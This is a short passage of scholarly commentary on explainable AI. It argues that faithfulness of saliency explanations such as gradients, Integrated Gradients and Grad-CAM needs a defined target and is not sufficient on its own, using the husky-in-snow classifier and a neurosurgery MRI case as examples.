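Putting faithfulness first seems right, but "faithful" has no definite meaning until somebody says what the explanation should be faithful to. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, for example, can rank two features in opposite orders and both be correct. Elisha and colleagues also put faithfulness first, calling it a cornerstone and designing all their new measures to test it. But faithfulness is not enough, since even a perfectly faithful Grad-CAM map could not have shown the neurosurgeons which MRI scan mattered.

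Once people have a precise enough question, they may not need a heatmap, because they can test the model directly, for example by showing the wolf classifier a husky in snow. They must first suspect that the snow matters, though, and a heatmap can prompt that suspicion. If they then test it on the model, an unfaithful map wastes their time or leaves the fault undiscovered. People who act on the map without a test, as a doctor with a single scan may have to, have no protection against its errors.
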